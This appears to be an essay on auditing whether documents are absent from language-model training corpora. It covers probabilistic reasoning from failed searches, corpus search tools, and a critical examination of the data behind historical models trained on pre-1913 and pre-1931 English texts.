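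The opposite case is a well-known Wikipedia page in a corpus that is supposed to include Wikipedia. If the auditor is 99% sure that the page is there, a failed search with 98% recall raises the probability of absence from 1% to only 34%, so it is still more likely that the search missed the page.

### Why archaeologists can infer from absence

Archaeologists rely on absence more than historians do. Efraim Wallach's 2019 explanation, as Brewer summarises it in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, is that people who settle in a place leave many durable, easily recognised objects, so a careful dig should find some of them.

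In the 1930s Judith Marquet-Krause dug at Et-Tell, which most scholars took to be the biblical city of Ai. She found no settlement from the Middle or Late Bronze Age, and many scholars concluded that the biblical story of the city's capture was not historical. Archaeologists had found a few pieces of pottery that might date from those periods, but dismissed them as strays because digging, building and erosion move objects.

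The strength of the inference depends on the search method. Suppose a dig has an 80% chance of finding remains from a period if people lived there, and an 8% chance of finding a stray object if nobody did. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that nobody lived there by 0.92 ÷ 0.20 = 4.6. If a survey on foot has chances of 20% and 2%, finding nothing multiplies those odds by only 0.98 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

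Searching a complete copy of an open corpus is like excavating an entire site, because a computer can read every document. Documents in the files also can't have rotted away, as buried objects can. However, the search may still fail to identify a document that is there.

### Searching an open corpus

Infini-gram, a search engine for training corpora, uses a suffix array to answer queries quickly without reading trillions of tokens each time. A suffix array lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other. The computer finds the phrase by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 40 steps for a trillion tokens.

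The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace finds long passages in a model's answer that occur word for word in the training data. This helps to explain the answer, but an auditor can't use it to look for an article that the model never quotes. Another tool, What's In My Big Data, counts and searches the text of several open corpora. An auditor using any such tool has to check that its index covers the corpus in question.

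An exact search fails if a single character in the phrase differs, so scanning errors can hide a text that is in the corpus. If the software misreads one character in 100 at random, a 60-character phrase has a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of being intact. If the article is in the corpus, searching for 20 separate phrases from it would almost certainly find at least one. If the software misreads one character in 20, each phrase has a 4.6% chance of being intact, and all 20 searches would fail about 39% of the time. Shorter phrases are more likely to be intact but also more likely to occur in other articles, especially formulaic ones such as death notices.

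Spelling reforms, new editions and hyphens at line breaks have the same effect as scanning errors. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of the problem with a "soft" search that accepts similar words. The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", it first lists words and phrases similar to "olympics" and discards any that don't occur in the corpus. It extends the rest with words similar to "gold", discards any combinations that don't occur, and then does the same for "medal". It can also skip or add words. A soft search of 1.4 trillion tokens usually takes less than 0.3 seconds.

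Yoneda and colleagues report that this search found test questions in training corpora that existing tools had missed, so those tools' recall was lower than their users may have assumed. But soft search also scores "gold medal" and "bronze medals" as fairly similar (0.62, where 1 is identical), which is useful for finding related text but could give an auditor the report of a different race. It also needs good word vectors, which may not exist for the town newspaper's language. In any language, a misread word or the name of a small place may not have a useful vector.

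Soft search keeps the order of the words, so it can miss a thorough paraphrase, and vectors learned from English text will not match an English article with its Dutch translation. Missing a translation matters to an auditor who wants to know whether the article's content reached the model, but not to one who only wants to know whether the corpus contains the article itself.

Auditors should measure recall for the kind of text they are looking for, because a search that finds most modern web articles may miss many scans of newspapers from the 1930s. They could collect 500 articles that they know are in the corpus, obtain separate copies from a library, and search for phrases from those copies. If the search finds 490 of the articles, recall is about 98% for articles like these.

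### The Black Writing and Thought Collection

In *Critical Confabulation*, Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) carried out a large search of this kind. They wanted to know whether language models could suggest plausible events to fill gaps in the recorded lives of little-known Black historical figures. A model trained on the sources could remember the answers, so they needed documents that the models had not seen.

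Their source was the Black Writing and Thought Collection, 20,686 documents from the early 1700s to modern times. It includes letters, speeches, plays, interviews and trial transcripts. Many of the documents had appeared in print, but a sizeable part had never circulated widely. The researchers considered membership tests too unreliable and chose the fully open OLMo 2 models. What's In My Big Data had no index for OLMo 2's training data, so they wrote their own search.

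The program searched the entire training set for every sentence of every document, and counted one match each time a sentence occurred in a training document. It classified documents with at least 100 matches as "seen".

| | Documents | Tokens | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 4,499 (22%) | 30.2 million | 6,700 tokens |
| Unseen | 16,187 (78%) | 30.8 million | 1,900 tokens |

The "seen" documents contain half of the collection's text and are on average three and a half times as long as the others. Some of this difference could arise simply because a longer document has more sentences to match. At about 20 tokens a sentence, an average "unseen" document has around 95 sentences. If the training data contained one complete copy of it, the program would find about 95 matches and still label it "unseen".

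The search can also label a document seen when it isn't in the training data, since a stock sentence such as "Thank you very much" could reach 100 matches by itself. Sui and colleagues expected some false positives and called it conservative to remove every document labelled seen. But the error that could spoil their experiment was missing a document the model had seen, and a threshold of 100 makes that error more common. A better measure would be the share of a document's sentences that occur together in one training document.

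To check the labels, they had an OLMo 2 model continue 500 seen and 500 unseen documents from their first 20 sentences. Its continuations resembled the real text slightly more for the seen documents (an average similarity of 0.301, against 0.278). This suggests that the labels partly reflect what was in the training data. However, widely quoted documents may also be easier to predict, and the check does not show how many "unseen" documents were in the training data.

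Without measuring the program's recall, no one can estimate how likely any one of the 16,187 documents is to be absent. If recall was 70% and the program wrongly reported 2% of absent documents as present, a negative result would raise a 50% prior probability of absence to 77%. That would be useful evidence about the collection as a whole but weak evidence that a particular letter is missing.

The researchers also looked for people whom the training data rarely mentions. They counted a name as unseen if it occurred fewer than 100 times. After removing people who appeared only in passing, they had 156 left. Because the threshold was not zero, some of these people may still be in the training data.

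### Do negative results add up?

Langlois and Seignobos thought that several uncertain inferences pointing the same way could together amount to certainty. The arithmetic supports this if the inferences are independent. Each negative membership test in the earlier table multiplies the odds of absence by 1.04, so 20 independent tests would raise the probability of absence from 50% to about 70%. It would take 95 such tests to provide as much evidence as one failed search of the open corpus.

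In practice, tests are seldom independent, so a second silence counts only to the extent that it would still be surprising after the first. Secular Frontier's *The Argument from Silence, Part 2* gives this rule in discussing ancient writers' silence about the empty tomb of Jesus.

Take a search with 98% recall, and suppose a second search also finds nothing. The result depends on how many of the texts missed by the first search would also escape the second:

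| Texts missed by the first search that the second also misses | Probability of absence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 2% (independent searches) | 99.96% |
| 50% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 98.0% |

If the first search missed an article because its scan was garbled, another exact search for the same phrase will miss it too. A soft search, or a search for the article's web address, is more likely to find it. Membership scores such as loss, zlib and Min-K% all use the same token probabilities, so five negative scores from one model may be little stronger evidence than one.

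Searching for many articles raises the same issue. Suppose an auditor picks 200 of the newspaper's 6,000 articles at random and finds none of them in the corpus. If the corpus contained 300 of the newspaper's articles, a search with 98% recall would have less than one chance in 20,000 of finding none of the 200. The auditor could reasonably conclude that the corpus has far fewer than 300, and perhaps none.

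But all 200 searches could fail for the same reason, such as a corpus that stores the language's accented letters in a different form from the search terms. If there is a 2% chance of such a fault, the 200 failures can multiply the odds of absence by at most 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50, and running more searches would not raise that limit.

To rule out such a fault, the auditor needs to search for something similar that is known to be in the corpus. Brewer describes a comparable argument by the geologist Robert Stern about rocks that form when one of the Earth's plates slides under another. Stern argued that if evidence of moving plates survives from two periods, it should also have survived from the period between them, so a gap there probably means that the plates were not moving. Similarly, if a search finds the newspaper's articles from 2015 and 2019 but none from 2017, a general fault in the search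 probably didn't cause the gap. The auditor would still have to check whether the website used a different format in 2017, just as a geologist has to consider whether a catastrophe destroyed the rocks of one period.

### What a model's ignorance is worth

A model's failure to answer questions about the town's 1954 flood is weak evidence that the corpus contains nothing about it, because models often can't reproduce what they trained on. OLMo 2's continuations of "seen" documents were barely better than those of unseen ones, and the Stockholm experiment found only a faint trace of a single exposure. Suppose a model answers a question about the flood correctly 30% of the time if it trained on a report of it, and 20% of the time by guessing if it didn't. A wrong answer then raises the probability that the report is missing from 50% to only 53%.

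The wording of the question can matter more than the training data. Sui and colleagues asked models to supply a missing event in the lives of their 156 people, and counted an answer as correct if it was similar enough to the real event. With the same training data, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model got between 20% and 49% right, depending on which of seven prompts they used. The results also show that a model can often guess well from context, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the corpus contains the source.

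Asking more models does not help much, because they tend to miss the same events. Of all the events, 38.5% were missed by at least 15 of the 19 models. If each model had missed 60% of the events independently of the others, that share would have been about 7%. The overlap might come partly from shared gaps in the training data, and partly from some events being much harder to guess from the rest of a person's life. Models did worst on events about a person's thoughts or opinions.

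A model's failure to describe an event can still be a useful lead. Brewer argues that scientists are right to take even weak evidence of absence seriously, because it prompts them to test their assumptions. Geologists have found no blueschist, a rock that forms where plates collide, from before about a billion years ago, so they have to ask whether it never formed or was later destroyed. An auditor whose model can't describe the flood has a similar reason to investigate. If the corpus is open, the auditor can then search it for the names of the river and the town, in every spelling the newspaper used.

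## Models trained only on old texts as a test of the method

An invented newspaper can show how the steps of an audit fit together, but testing the method requires a corpus whose gaps are already understood. Corpora limited to texts from before a cutoff year are good candidates, because historians have spent generations working out what the written record of earlier centuries lacks. Several teams have recently trained language models on such corpora, mostly to study how a model handles later events and ideas. Most of the models are in English, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) presents Polish models trained on 3.1 billion words from before 1918.

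### The 1913 model

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model released in June 2026, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They wanted a model with no hindsight, so that social scientists could study how the world looked before the First World War.

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Institutional Books (Harvard Library) | 97.68% |
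| British Library books | 1.69% |
| Hansard (debates in Parliament) | 0.36% |
| Royal Society papers | 0.13% |
| Old Bailey trials | 0.07% |
| Five smaller collections | 0.06% |

Institutional Books contains the text of volumes that Google scanned from Harvard's shelves. According to Luo and colleagues, it leans towards American publications, and the British collections add coverage of the UK. They acknowledge that the corpus does not represent other English-speaking regions or sources in other languages. They describe the model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview" and did not study how the mix of sources affects it.

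Some later text got into the training data anyway. When asked when Czechoslovakia was founded, the model answered 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the answer to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. They had filtered Harvard's volumes by the main date in the catalogue record, which for a series may be the year it started rather than the year the volume was printed. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because its training data included a recent volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789.

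To measure the leak, they tested the model on 1,168 events from after the cutoff. By their strict standard, the most successful version got 0.1% right, or about one event. But it got only 6.2% of 576 earlier events right, so the test would miss most leaks. If the model recalls leaked events as rarely as earlier ones, one correct answer would correspond to about 16 leaked events. They also warn that the test would not detect modern social values that had leaked into the model.

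### Talkie

Talkie has 13 billion parameters and a larger corpus, 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) list its sources in *Introducing talkie* as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law, and credit the Harvard team, the Internet Archive and the Common Pile project. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They used mainly English texts because checking the data requires familiarity with the documents, and English is their native language. They call adding other languages a high priority, partly to widen the range of perspectives.

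Researchers trained a model only on old texts to test whether it could go beyond its training data by anticipating later events, arriving at later inventions or learning to write computer programs from a few examples. In an early test of whether it could anticipate events, they measured the probability it assigned to nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. It assigned lower probabilities to descriptions of events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

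Levine and colleagues acknowledge several faults in their release post. They found that talkie's training text included some material from after 1930, since the model could give details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The post also describes such models as "contamination-free by construction", which is true only if the texts are dated correctly. Bad scans also hurt performance. For the same computing power, models trained on conventionally scanned text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Levine and colleagues also used modern Claude models to train talkie for conversation, which they admit affects how it answers.

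### The historians' critique

In July 2026, the history website Active History published *The Archive is Not a Toy*, a criticism of talkie by Polay, Farr and Jack, two doctoral students in history and one in computer science. They argue that talkie's developers used print that was easy to obtain, left out handwriting and other languages, and did not disclose their training data. In their view, the model presents the narrowest slice of the past as the voice of 1930. Their examples include an answer defending racial segregation in teaching and another calling women intellectually inferior to men.

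Farr had met two of the three developers five months before the release and asked them what the corpus would leave out and how they would acknowledge the gaps. By Farr's account, they showed only vague interest and considered the questions outside their scope. The release post thanks Farr, among many others, for "helpful discussions".

There is no known reply to the critique. The closest thing to one is Levine's earlier promise, in April, to publish more about the corpus and to "do our best to share the data or at least scripts to reproduce it" (reported in Willison 2026).

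The criticisms concern different things, and each needs a different remedy:

| Criticism | What it concerns | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No handwriting, no other languages | Corpus | More sources |
| Undisclosed training data | Corpus | Publish the data or a list of titles |
| "An LM from 1930" as a slogan | Framing | Describe it as a model of selected English print |
| No evidence that it can predict | Framing | Publish forecasting tests |
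| A chat page that invites people to question "1930" | Interface | Show the sources and their limits beside the answers |
| A warning that says only "potentially inappropriate" | Interface | Explain that the answer reflects a narrow set of writers |

The strongest criticism of the corpus is about disclosure. The team lists only types of sources, so readers cannot check which newspapers or whose books it used. Polay and colleagues can say only that white, male and elite writers "likely" dominate the corpus. That is very plausible, but two offensive answers do not measure those writers' share of it. Polay and colleagues also write, without offering evidence, that belief in women's intellectual inferiority was largely confined to the white elite. A corpus of print could not settle this, because people outside the elite published much less.

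The developers concede that the ephemeral and multilingual material needed for a nearly full archive does not exist in machine-readable form. This is right about most letters and diaries, but it excuses them too easily on printed books. Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Institutional Books — Enriched Text* that keeping only English discards half of the Harvard collection. The developers therefore had books in other languages available and chose not to use them, for a reason they stated openly.

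The critics are also right that there is no evidence of predictive skill. Later events should score as surprising for a model that never trained on them, whether or not it can forecast. But the critics exaggerate when they write that the release post assertively claims such skill, since Levine and colleagues call their measurement an early attempt and promise better tests. Gaps in the corpus would also affect forecasts. A model trained on English print lacks most of what supporters of Indian independence wrote in Indian languages, so it might assign independence in 1947 a lower probability than a well-informed reader in 1930 would have.

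The objection to the interface would stand even if the corpus were perfectly representative. People in 1930 disagreed about race and women's abilities, and a chatbot that gives one confident answer hides that disagreement. The developers resisted adding guardrails because they did not want to put "their thumb on the scale". That is fair for a research model, since guardrails would hide what the model learned from the corpus, but it is a poor reason to leave visitors to a public chat page without an explanation, because adding one would not change the model.

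### What the documentation of the 1913 corpus shows

TypewriterLM's corpus is a better subject for an audit than talkie's because its developers list every source and its size. They also describe their filters and plot the number of tokens per decade, with most tokens falling between 1800 and 1900. But they do not report how many volumes each filter removed, where the books were published, or what happened to volumes without a clear date.

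Most of the corpus is also documented in *Institutional Books 1.0*, where Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) provide each volume's title, author, dates, language, subject and scan quality when known. They warn that a periodical's date fields tend to cover the publication's whole run, and they include a field that identifies such records. Anyone who had read this documentation closely could have prevented the leak.

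The same mistake may have removed old text as well as letting in new text. If Luo and colleagues applied their starting year of 1700 to each journal's founding date, they excluded every volume of any journal founded before then, even volumes printed in the 1850s. Articles from the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions*, which began in 1665, may still be in the corpus through the separate Royal Society collection, but other old serials have no such backup.

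The scan-quality filter probably removed much more. Luo and colleagues kept a Harvard volume only if two quality scores were above 92, presumably the one Google supplied and the one the Harvard team calculated. Both scores average about 88, so an average volume would fail. About 53 billion of the collection's 106 billion English tokens reached the corpus, though the two teams used different tokenizers. The cutoff year cannot explain most of this loss, because only 16% of the volumes with a usable date, across all languages, are from 1910 or later. The most likely causes are the quality filter and the handling of undated volumes.

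Two smaller rules also removed material that historians would want. One discarded any paragraph in the Harvard books shorter than 100 characters, which would include many lines of dialogue in plays. The other removed publishers' addresses and book prices from title pages to keep out modern additions, but historians use these details to establish where a book came from and who could afford it. Lowry-Duda and colleagues prefer to label most such material so that each user can decide what to drop. A developer starting from their version could publish a list of the excluded labels.

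### Losses before collection

The people who built the 1913 corpus did not cause most of its losses. Most speech and private writing never reached print, and Harvard bought only some of what did. Google listed 1,075,899 Harvard volumes, but the Harvard team could not retrieve 70,922 of them and suspects that at least some were never scanned. The team released 983,004 volumes that had usable text and that it believed were out of copyright.

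Harvard collected books for scholars, and the subjects reflect this. A classifier assigned 13% of the listed volumes to law, 12% to philosophy, psychology and religion, and less than 2% to technology. These figures cover all languages, so the English part may differ. Cargnelutti and colleagues caution that nobody assembled the collection "to give a balanced perspective on any topic". A model that uses it for almost all its training data will be trained on far more writing by judges and clergymen than on the kind of writing mill workers read for leisure.

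Newspapers are the most obvious gap, since no newspaper collection appears among the ten sources. Part of the reason is that many newspapers have not been digitised. Boston Public Library, for example, has tens of millions of newspaper pages on microfilm and has digitised roughly three million. But some text was available. *Pre-1900 Corpus*, the training data for another historical model, GPT-1900, includes American newspapers from a dataset that Luo and colleagues cite but did not use. It also lists the year, title, source and scan quality of each document, which is the kind of information an auditor needs.

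### A list of what was published

An environmental scan of the 1913 corpus would need more than one list of publications, because books went missing at different points.

Harvard's library catalogue would help isolate the effect of scanning. Harvard Library publishes its bibliographic data openly, so an auditor could find books that Harvard owns but that are missing from the scans. The auditor would need to account for acquisition dates, because Harvard may have acquired an old book after Google finished scanning. This comparison could not identify books that Harvard never acquired.

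For works printed before 1801, the *English Short Title Catalogue* is the best starting point. It covers works printed in Britain and its colonies and English-language works printed elsewhere, and it draws on the holdings of many libraries. The choice is harder for the nineteenth century. The *Nineteenth Century Short Title Catalogue* relies partly on Harvard's holdings, so it would make Harvard's collection look more complete than it is. Booksellers' lists from the time, such as the *English Catalogue of Books*, are more independent and more like the newspaper directories that advertisers used, but they omit many pamphlets and privately printed works.

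An auditor would then draw a random sample from the list. If 20 of 500 sampled titles turn up in the corpus, the estimated coverage is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.6% to 6.1%. Harvard's data include library control numbers for many volumes, which makes matching easier, but different editions have different numbers. The auditor would also have to match titles and authors, or a novel present only in an 1880 reprint would count as missing.

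### What could be measured now

Much of this work needs only public data. The table separates what Luo and colleagues have done from proposals that nobody is known to have carried out.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| List the sources and their sizes | Done |
| Trace leaked answers to their sources | Done for two answers |
| Count the serial volumes printed after 1913 | Proposal |
| Calculate removal rates for the quality filter | Proposal |
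| Find where the books were published | Proposal |
| Compare the corpus with a list of publications | Proposal |
| Estimate what both Harvard and the British Library lack | Proposal |
| Search the corpus for events reported in newspapers | Proposal |

To count the leaked serials, an auditor would select the Harvard records marked as continuing publications, apply the filters that Luo and colleagues describe, and check the remaining volumes for dates after 1913. The auditor would have to look for these dates in the text itself, because the catalogue dates caused the problem.

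The quality filter is just as easy to rerun, since both scores are public. The auditor would calculate the share of volumes the filter removes in each decade and subject. Eighteenth-century books deserve particular attention because requiring both scores to exceed 92 may remove an unusually large share of them. Cargnelutti and colleagues found that the two scores differ by about ten points for that century. Harvard also has only about 13,000 dated volumes from the eighteenth century, compared with 470,000 from the nineteenth.

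The data released for each volume do not include the place of publication. An auditor would have to look it up through the library control numbers, and could then report what percentage of the corpus was published in the United States instead of saying only that it leans that way. The same figures would show whether other English-speaking regions are really absent. They may not be, since a library of Harvard's size presumably has some books printed in Calcutta or Sydney.

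An auditor could use the British Library's scanned books to roughly check Harvard's coverage. If Harvard's scans contained 40% of a random sample of English works from the British Library, they would probably contain a smaller share of everything printed, because both collections favour well-known works. The auditor would have to compare works rather than volumes, since one novel may fill three volumes.

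A comparison with newspapers would show more directly what a corpus of library books leaves out. English (2026), in *Historical newspapers dataset released*, announced a collection from Boston Public Library with 1,473,635 scans from 1795 to 1930 and over 16 billion tokens. An auditor could draw 500 local events, such as strikes, fires and court cases, from issues printed before 1914, and search the 1913 corpus for the names and places in each report. The Great Boston Fire of 1872, which many books describe, could be used to check that the search works. The share of events the search missed, corrected for its measured recall, would estimate how much of a city's recorded daily life is missing from the model's training corpus.
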